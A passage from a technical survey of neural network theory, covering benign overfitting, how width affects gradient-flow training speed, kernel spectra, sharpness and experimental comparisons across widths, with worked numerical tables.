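which is the prediction of ridge regression. The fitted function therefore follows the ridge solution almost everywhere and jumps to the noisy target at each training input. Ridge regression with a fixed positive penalty has an excess error that vanishes as n grows, under mild conditions on the true function, so this interpolation is benign if the spikes become narrow fast enough. Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues proposed this remedy in *Mind the Spikes* (2023). For a wide network, they add small, rapid oscillations to the activation, which give its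 tangent kernel a spike.

The spike plays the same role as the 10,000 weak directions. By changing the kernel's shape, it also raises every eigenvalue of the kernel matrix by ρ, so the network fits the noise faster and predicts better.

### A theorem for trained ReLU networks

The survey *Deep Learning: A Statistical Viewpoint* (Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, 2021) covers benign overfitting in linear and kernel regression. There is no formula for the function a finite network learns, so a proof has to follow the training itself. Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan attempt such a proof for gradient flow under kernel scaling in *Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2024). They assume that the inputs are drawn uniformly from a sphere and that the targets lie between −1 and 1. They train only the input weights, and the network's output starts at zero.

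They compare the trained network with an imaginary twin that starts from the same weights but trains on the whole distribution of data. The distance between the twin and the true function is the approximation error, and the distance between the two networks is the estimation error. Both should be at most ε/2 at the time

T = (2/λ_ε) log(2/ε),

where λ_ε is the smallest kernel eigenvalue among the directions needed to represent the true function to within ε/4. The eigenvalues here belong to the kernel averaged over all inputs, and the largest is 1/(4d), so T is at least 8d·log(2/ε).

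If the leading d directions are enough, the width must be well above d⁵, ignoring logarithmic factors. More complicated functions need longer training, wider networks and more examples. The constants are large even in the simplest case. For ε = 0.1, one of the explicit conditions requires more than 10⁴⁶ examples.

Training for a time T should also bring the training error close to zero, but this part of the proof contains a mistake. Park and colleagues claim that every eigenvalue of the n-by-n kernel matrix is at least n/(5d). The smallest eigenvalue of the limit kernel matrix is at most ½, as in Du and colleagues' setting, so the claim can hold only if n is at most 2.5d, but the theorem assumes that n is much larger than d. The mistake comes from applying a bound for the d-by-d matrix XᵀX to the n-by-n matrix XXᵀ, which has at least n − d zero eigenvalues.

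The convexity argument for random features implies that, with a constant kernel, at least a fraction exp(−2T/n) of the squared noise remains in the training error at time T. For n = 100d, ε = 0.1 and the smallest possible T, this lower bound is 62 per cent. If the network predicts well at that time, the reason is early stopping, because it has not yet interpolated the labels. The approximation bound does not use the faulty step, but the proof of the estimation bound relies on results that do. The theorem therefore does not establish benign overfitting for these networks.

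### Nearly perpendicular inputs

Classification results cover networks whose neurons move, but they require very high-dimensional inputs. *Implicit Regularization and Benign Overfitting for Neural Networks in High Dimensions* (Frei, 2023) presents joint work on nearly perpendicular inputs, where the squared length of each input must be much larger than n times the largest inner product between two different inputs. Standard Gaussian inputs satisfy this if d is at least of order n², up to logarithmic factors, so 1,000 examples require about a million dimensions.

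The networks have one hidden layer, fixed output weights and the leaky ReLU activation, which multiplies negative numbers by a small positive constant instead of replacing them with zero. Under the logistic loss, the weights converge in direction to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin. On nearly perpendicular inputs, every such point has a simple structure, whatever the width and the starting weights. The input weights of all neurons lie in a single plane, and the predicted class is the sign of z·x, where

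z = s₁y₁x₁ + … + s_n y_n x_n

and the positive weights s_i differ by at most a constant factor. The network can represent very complicated boundaries between the classes, but it learns a flat one.

Suppose each input is μ or −μ, depending on its true class, plus a standard Gaussian vector, and a share p of the labels is wrong. Take n = 100 inputs in a million dimensions, with ten wrong labels and equal weights s_i = 1. Then z is 80μ plus a signed sum of the 100 Gaussian vectors. The table gives the average of y(z·x), a quantity that is positive when the prediction agrees with the label y. For new inputs, y is the true class.

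| Length of μ | New inputs | Random variation on new inputs | Training inputs with wrong labels | Errors on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 998,000 | 42% |
| 30 | 72,000 | 10,300 | 928,000 | almost none |
| 150 | 1,800,000 | 15,600 | −800,000 | almost none |

Each training input's random vector adds about a million to that input's score. It adds only about 1,000, with a random sign, to the score of a new input, and all 100 random vectors together add about 10,000. With |μ| = 30, the random vectors fit the wrong labels without disturbing predictions on new inputs, so overfitting is benign. With |μ| = 5, the classifier fits every label but has hardly learned the signal. With |μ| = 150, the signal is so strong that this simple sum does not fit the wrong labels at all.

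Frei gives a bound for any z of this form, provided p is not too large. The error rate on new examples with equally noisy labels is at most p + exp(−n|μ|⁴/(Cd)) for some constant C, and no classifier can do better than p. The number of neurons does not appear in the bound.

*Training shallow ReLU networks on noisy data using hinge loss* (George, Murray and colleagues, 2023) proves that all three outcomes also occur in ReLU networks trained by gradient descent. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yf(x)), becomes zero once an example has a margin of 1. Let γ be the share of each input's squared length that comes from the signal. Overfitting is benign if γ lies between √(log n/d) and 1/n, up to constants. With a weaker signal, the network can fit all labels and still misclassify a fixed share of new inputs, even though a perfect classifier exists. With a stronger signal, the wrongly labelled examples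 eventually activate no neurons, so the network never fits them, and it predicts well.

The width only has to be of order log n in the benign case, and signal strength determines whether overfitting is benign or harmful. The data models behind such results may exaggerate the danger of overfitting. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the harmful overfitting predicted for noisy data is rare in practice. They attribute the mismatch to data models that treat the noise as uniform, when in reality it varies.

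### Accurate predictions from a poor fit

Fitting the training data well can be harmful even without noise. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Ranade and Sahai (2026) study linear regression in which every training input has the same signal coordinate, √γ, and a private part of squared length d. The private parts of different training inputs are perpendicular to each other. All training targets are 1. For a new input, the target is its signal coordinate divided by √γ, and its private part is random.

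The kernel matrix has one eigenvalue of nγ + d, along which the target lies, and n − 1 eigenvalues equal to d. For γ = 100, d = 50,000 and n = 100 these are 60,000 and 50,000, so the rates are nearly uniform and very fast. By symmetry, gradient flow from zero learns a·(x₁ + … + x_n) for some number a. This predicts a(nγ + d) on the training inputs, and its expected squared error on new inputs is

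(anγ − 1)² + a²nd.

| | a | Prediction on training inputs | Training error | Error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero function | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Interpolation | 1/60,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Best a for new inputs | 1/10,500 | 5.7 | 22 | 0.05 |

Interpolation relies mostly on the private part of each training input and learns only a sixth of the signal. This is the failure shown in the last rows of the earlier table, since e₀ is 501 and n is 100. Learning more of the signal means overshooting every training target. Ranade and Sahai call this benign misfitting and show that it is unavoidable for linear combinations of the training inputs when n is well above d/γ² (here 5) but well below d/γ (here 500). In that range, every such predictor with a small error on new inputs has a larger training error than the zero function.

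Gradient flow never reaches that point, because it increases a from zero to 1/60,000 and stops. Stochastic gradient descent can reach it if it uses each example once with a large step size. The training error may then rise throughout the run while predictions improve.

### Equal speed, different predictions

*Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi, 2026) compares two optimisers in an experiment that separates the speed of fitting from its effect on new data. One is gradient descent. The other, an idealised version of the large-network optimiser Muon, sets all nonzero singular values of the gradient matrix to 1 before each step. Each input is the sum of a signal matrix shared within its class and a random rank-one matrix. The classifier can use the random matrix to memorise a wrong label.

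In their main experiment there are 100 examples, and each label is wrong with probability 0.45. If the random matrices share one singular direction, late in training the spectral method classifies new inputs almost perfectly and gradient descent is close to chance. If the matrices have different directions, gradient descent does much better than the spectral method. Both methods fit every label from the first step in both settings, so these differences can't be detected from the training error.

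Braun and colleagues show that one spectral step can produce a classifier that fits all the labels and generalises well, while further steps lead to one with much higher error. If the random matrices are exactly perpendicular and have different directions, the signal disappears from the direction in which the weights eventually grow. Small chance overlaps between the matrices restore enough signal for the error to fall exponentially with n.

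### From width to speed to generalisation

These results do not support the inference that wider networks generalise better because they train faster. When a student has more neurons than the teacher, its error decays more slowly. Under kernel scaling, extra width raises the decay rate at most to that of the limit kernel, and under a plain sum, much of the gain is a change in the unit of time.

If a wider network trains faster because its whole kernel is larger, it reaches the same function sooner. Whether this helps at a fixed stopping time depends on how much noise the slower network would have fitted by then. Mallinar and colleagues trained a ReLU network to learn a constant function from noisy targets. For every training set size, the test error came close to its optimum early on, then rose as the training error fell below the noise variance. It settled at a higher level that hardly depended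 on the training set size. Doubling the speed of such a network without shortening its training moves it further into the phase where fitting noise raises the test error.

If the wider network trains faster because rates near zero have risen to the level of the other slow rates, noise does less harm, as in the first three rows of the table for linear regression. But raising all the slow rates to match the fast ones destroys the signal, as in the last two rows.

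The inference from faster training to less harm from noise works best for random features. Once m exceeds n, adding neurons makes the kernel's spectrum more even by moving its smallest eigenvalues away from zero. This speeds up the end of training and makes the minimum-norm interpolator much less sensitive to noise. Both improvements stop when the kernel reaches its infinite-width limit. If that limit is a ReLU tangent kernel with d = 10, fitting the noise still adds about a tenth of the noise variance to the test error, however many neurons the network has.

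## Training curves measured at different widths

Experiments on width rarely follow gradient flow. Most train networks with steps of finite size, often on fresh data, and report how many steps it takes to reach a given loss. Whether such results bear on the theory depends on the scaling, the step size and the data.

### Better conditioning in wider students

*The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2026) reports that wider student networks learn to match the outputs of a teacher network in fewer steps. The simplest students have one hidden layer of 8, 16, 32 or 64 neurons and learn from a teacher of width 8. The networks have eight inputs, eight outputs and either ReLU or sigmoid activations, and every step uses a fresh batch of Gaussian inputs. The step size is 0.1 for stochastic gradient descent and 0.01 for Adam, an optimiser that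 adapts the step to each weight. Training stops once the squared error falls below 5 × 10⁻⁵.

All student networks use the maximal update parametrisation (μP), which extends mean-field scaling to deep networks. It sets the starting weights and step sizes so that neurons in every layer change by a similar amount at any width. This removes the speed-up that wider networks would get if their neurons were summed without rescaling.

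In students with three hidden layers, every increase in width reduced the number of steps to convergence. It also reduced the largest eigenvalue and the condition number of the Hessian at the end of training. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and its eigenvalues measure the curvature of the loss along different directions. The condition number is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest positive one. It also fell with width in convolutional and transformer students, and in networks trained directly on 200 examples of California house prices or on CIFAR-10.

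Sareen and colleagues explain the better conditioning by splitting neurons. Replacing one neuron with k copies that have the same input weights, and dividing its output weights equally among them, leaves the function unchanged. It also divides the curvature along the input weights by k and multiplies the curvature along the output weights by k. If these curvatures start at 100 and 1, ten copies make both equal to 10 and reduce the condition number from 100 to 1. A hundred copies reverse the two curvatures and return the condition number to 100, so more copies are not always better. In a ReLU network, rescaling a neuron's input and output weights can have a similar effect without extra neurons.

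The predicted eigenvalues matched those of a small trained student to within 0.2 per cent. But as Sareen and colleagues say, the theory proves only that well-conditioned minima exist in wider networks, not that gradient descent finds them.

These findings can be reconciled with the proofs that surplus neurons slow training down, because the condition number leaves out directions with zero curvature, and splitting a neuron creates such directions. Along some of them, the loss rises only with the fourth power of the distance, as it does for surplus quadratic neurons, and this causes the slow tail. A threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁵ can also end training before the tail matters. In the earlier calculation with quadratic neurons, the student with 1,000 neurons would reach this threshold before the student with one.

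The fall in the largest eigenvalue is weaker evidence than the fall in the condition number, because a change in the scale of the output can also lower the largest eigenvalue.

### The best step size at different widths

One way to make a comparison in steps fair is to tune the step size at each width. Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons*, analyse this for a linear network with a trained m-by-m matrix between two fixed random layers. The model is equivalent to linear regression on random features. With the loss divided by n, the residual after T steps is exactly

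r(T) = (I − ηK_m/n)ᵀ r(0),

where the superscript here means the T-th power. The kernel K_m approaches a limit as m grows.

The paper's numerical example uses n = 4 training points. The limit kernel has eigenvalues 7, 4, 2 and 1, and the target has an equal component along each eigenvector. The largest stable step size is 2n/λ_max, or about 1.14, and the best step size for long training is 2n/(λ_max + λ_min), which is 1. The table gives the loss of the infinitely wide network after ten steps, from a starting value of 0.5.

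| Step size | Loss after 10 steps | Slowest part of the residual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | eigenvalue 1 |
| 0.57 | 0.0059 | eigenvalue 1 |
| 1 | 0.00079 | eigenvalues 1 and 7, equally |
| 1.12 | 0.055 | eigenvalue 7 |

Training is fastest at a step size below the stability limit, because near the limit the residual along the direction with the largest eigenvalue changes sign at every step and hardly shrinks. The best step size depends on both the largest and smallest eigenvalues, so comparing only the largest eigenvalues of two networks is not enough to tell which trains faster.

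At finite width m, the best step size differs from its infinite-width limit by an amount of order 1/√m. The relative difference in the optimised loss after T steps is of order T/√m, because a small error in the kernel compounds over the steps. If the step size tuned at width m is used on an infinitely wide network, the loss exceeds its optimised value by a relative amount of order T²/m. For ten steps and 10,000 neurons, these two relative differences in loss are about 0.1 and 0.01, ignoring constants. A step size tuned on a narrow network therefore works well on a wide one if T is small compared with √m. Sakai and Imaizumi checked the rates at widths from 256 to about a million, with 256 random starts at each width, and the measured exponents were close to the predicted ones.

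The result also limits how much width can speed up training in this model. To leading order, the difference between the optimised losses at finite and infinite width is Gaussian with mean zero, so a narrow network is about as likely to train faster than the infinite-width limit as to train more slowly. Any systematic advantage of width must come from smaller terms, consistent with the 1/m gain in the two-point random features example.

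### Curvature and the largest stable step

When all layers train, the curvature changes during training, and width affects how much. For the squared loss, the Hessian is

Σ_i ∇f(x_i)∇f(x_i)ᵀ − Σ_i r_i ∇²f(x_i),

where ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. The first sum has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the tangent kernel matrix, and the second sum vanishes with the residual. Near interpolation, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, known as the sharpness, is therefore λ_max of the tangent kernel. As with a constant kernel, gradient descent becomes unstable once this exceeds 2/η.

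Wider networks can need fewer training steps, an advantage that does not appear when error is plotted against flow time. One example is a two-layer linear network with one input and width m. Under kernel scaling with target w* = 10, its tangent kernel starts near 2 and ends near 2√(1 + 100/m), so the final sharpness is lower at larger widths. If another part of the residual decays separately with a constant eigenvalue of 0.1, and the step size is one divided by the final sharpness, a wider network takes larger steps and reduces that part in fewer of them.

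| Width m | Final sharpness | Flow time until 1 per cent of the slow part is left | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.6 | 46 | about 300 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 46 | about 130 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 46 | about 95 |

Under gradient flow, all three networks remove the slow part of the error at the same rate. But in the narrow network, the growing curvature along the fast direction forces gradient descent to take shorter steps in every direction.

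Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured how curvature changes along gradient flow. They trained tanh networks with two hidden layers, at six widths from 32 to 1,024, on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They used cross-entropy loss, which extends the logistic loss to several classes. They solved the flow equation with a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method and kept the steps short relative to the current curvature.

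Under kernel scaling, sharpness rose less in wider networks, averaged over five random starts. The ratio of peak to initial sharpness approached one as width increased, as expected if the kernel of a very wide network stays constant. The conventional software scaling gave a similar pattern, but five starts were too few to tell whether the peak still decreased from width 512 to width 1,024.

Gradient flow can greatly increase sharpness in networks of ordinary size. Cohen and colleagues found that training on CIFAR-10 with gradient flow raised the sharpness of a VGG network, a common type of image classifier, from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. The largest stable step at that peak is about 350 times smaller than at the start.

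When the sharpness reaches 2/η, it usually stays near that value, while the loss oscillates but continues to fall over longer periods. Cohen and colleagues call this the edge of stability. Larger steps can still speed up training in this regime. One of their networks needed 3,700 steps with a step size that stayed stable throughout, but only 1,000 with a larger one. However, gradient descent at the edge of stability no longer follows the gradient flow path, so its training curve does not measure the speed of gradient flow.

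*Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) re-examined what makes sharpness rise under the squared loss. It confirmed the effect of depth but left width off its list of key factors because of a discrepancy in the results. The effect of width that Cohen and colleagues measured with cross-entropy may therefore not hold for the squared loss, which most gradient flow theory uses.

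Training does not always benefit from the largest usable step. In *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening* (2025), the best step size for a two-layer ReLU network on CIFAR-10 was about 0.12, and raising the step size from 0.1 to 0.3 slowed training by about 50 per cent. *A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling* considers an optimiser that adjusts its step size automatically. Over some range of widths, adding parameters increases the effective step size by more than it increases the computation needed per step, but beyond a certain width it does not.

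### Where loss curves agree and where they part

If a network is already close to its infinite-width limit, extra neurons cannot change its training curve much. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) looked for the width at which networks get this close under μP. They trained residual image classifiers and transformers, using each example only once in most runs.

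| Task | Width at which loss curves nearly agree | Length of training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m images | 128 | one pass through 5 million images |
| ImageNet | about 512 | four passes with altered copies of the images |
| Wikitext-103 text | about 4,000 | one pass |

The networks' predictions on individual test inputs also became more similar as width increased, which is stronger evidence of a common limit than similar losses are. Agreement lasted longer in wider networks. On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, the loss curves coincided at first, then the narrower networks fell behind one after another.

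Part of the gap between narrow and wide networks comes from random starting weights, and averaging the outputs of many networks removes that part. But the average of several narrow networks still did worse than one wide network. Vyas and colleagues traced the cause of this remaining gap in small networks that had an almost constant kernel and learned a quadratic polynomial of five inputs. The kernel's eigenvalues hardly depended on width, but in narrow networks more of the target lay along directions with small eigenvalues.

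A narrow network can train considerably more slowly than a wide one with the same eigenvalues if more of its target lies along the slow eigenvectors. Suppose the smallest eigenvalue is 0.01 in both networks, and 1 per cent of the squared target lies along its eigenvector in the wide network but 4 per cent in the narrow one. Once the error along the other eigenvectors has decayed, both losses fall at the same exponential rate, but the narrow network's loss is four times as large and takes about 69 units of time longer to reach any given value.

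In the same study, Vyas and colleagues directly tested how scaling changes the effect of width. They trained four-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, using settings that made the two scalings identical at width 128. Under kernel scaling, wider networks trained more slowly, and their kernels aligned less with the target. Under μP, wider networks trained slightly faster. The kernel-scaling result fits Jacot and colleagues' suspicion that narrow networks benefit from a kernel that grows during training. The comparison also shows that whether wider networks train faster can depend on the scaling, even with the same data and architecture.

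When networks train on the same data repeatedly, width can affect training error and test error differently. Vyas and colleagues trained networks on 200,000 images for many passes. Even the widest networks still differed in their tiny training losses, but their test performance was almost the same. With 50,000 images and noise in half of the labels, some averages of narrow networks predicted better than averages of wide ones.

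More recent work compares models whose training time grows with their size. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) divides each model's loss and computation by their values at the end of training, and finds that the curves then nearly coincide. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) reports the same for families of language models, provided that the step-size schedule, the number of training tokens per parameter and a time constant of the optimiser stay fixed. This implies that after the same fraction of their total computation, the models have nearly the same loss relative to their final loss. It cannot show that two models train equally fast, because dividing by each model's total computation removes its time scale.

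### Which comparisons test gradient flow

A test of gradient flow needs steps small enough that shrinking them further would not change the training curve plotted against flow time. Even then, the choice of horizontal axis can change how networks of different widths compare. *The proton structure one mode at a time* (2026) compares a network with hidden layers of 25 and 20 neurons to one with two hidden layers of 500 on a particle physics problem. The larger network needs a step size of 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻⁶ because its largest kernel eigenvalues are larger, so the same number of steps covers a tenth as much flow time. The study treats the plot against flow time as the fair comparison.

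Training with a tuned step size shows how many updates a network needs in practice, but it can obscure the predicted effects of width. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025), three-layer networks with widths up to 1,024 departed from the predicted scaling after a few updates when trained at their best step size.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018) found in *The Effect of Network Width on the Performance of Large-batch Training* that wider networks could use larger batches without needing more passes through the data. This is useful for distributed training, but it does not isolate the effect of width, because they tuned the step size for each network and held the total number of parameters fixed, which made the wider networks shallower.

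Runs that draw a fresh batch at every step can test how fast training goes but not which interpolator it selects, because they have no fixed training set to interpolate. Runs on a fixed training set can help identify the interpolator only if they also record predictions on other inputs.

| Study | Data | Step size | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sareen and colleagues | mostly fresh batches | set by μP | steps to a chosen loss, not the late tail |
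| Sakai and Imaizumi | four fixed examples | tuned at each width | number of steps when the kernel is constant |
| Cohen and colleagues | 5,000 fixed images | Runge–Kutta solution of the flow | change in curvature under gradient flow |
| Vyas and colleagues | mostly a single pass | set by μP | closeness of losses and predictions to a limit |
| Chen and colleagues | fixed, repeated | tuned for each network | trade-off between width and depth |

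An experiment can differ from the theorem it accompanies even when the data are fixed and the scaling is suitable. In *On the Optimization and Generalization of Overparameterized Implicit Neural Networks*, Gao and Gao (2022) trained networks that replace a stack of layers with a single layer whose output solves an equation. The training data were 500 handwritten zeros and ones. Wider networks reduced the training loss faster, but the exponential rate in the paper's theorem does not include the width. Neither does the rate in Du and colleagues' theorem for ordinary ReLU networks.

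Experiments can also show that training succeeds without showing how fast. *Training-Loss Guarantees for Muon with Finite-Step Newton--Schulz Orthogonalization* (2026) trained student networks at six widths, with five random starts each, on one fixed data set. All 30 runs reached the target loss, and the kernel changed less in wider networks. The widths tested were many orders of magnitude smaller than the theorem requires.

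### A cleaner comparison

*Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) comes close to a direct test by training networks of width 64, 128, 256 and 512 on a known function of points on a sphere in five dimensions, and comparing each with gradient descent under the infinite-width kernel. The step size is a tenth of the stability limit for that kernel. After a short initial phase, the gap between the network's predictions and the kernel method's shrinks during training and is smaller for wider networks. Test error also approaches that of the kernel method as width increases.

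The cleanest comparison would also solve gradient flow numerically, as Cohen and colleagues did, and record the training residual. It would use one small training set, the squared loss and a smooth activation, since gradient flow need not have a unique solution for ReLU. Each network would start from zero output, and each width would need many random starts to separate a systematic effect from chance. Running the experiment once under kernel scaling and once under mean-field scaling, with time sped up by a factor of m, would show which effects of width depend on the scaling.

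Training also has to last long enough to reveal a slow tail. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* measures distances from the limit after 1, 5, 10 and 15 full-batch steps, which is too few. With Runge–Kutta steps of length 1/λ_max, reducing the slowest part of the residual by a factor of 2.7 takes about λ_max/λ_min steps. If this ratio is 10,000, each such reduction requires 40,000 gradient evaluations on the whole training set, so the data set has to be small.

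At fixed flow times, the experiment would record the residual vector, the kernel's eigenvalues, the sharpness and the predictions on a set of new inputs. If rescaling time by a constant made the residual curves and predictions of two widths coincide, the widths would differ only in training speed. A single run would also give an estimate of the number of gradient descent steps. Following the flow with steps of size 2/λ_max(t) takes about ½∫λ_max(t) dt steps, so one network could need more flow time than another but fewer steps.

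Comparing predictions at equal times would confuse how fast each network trains with which function it learns, because the slower network has fitted less of the data. Comparing them at equal residuals would largely remove this difference. Training until the residual is negligible would show whether the networks reach different interpolators.
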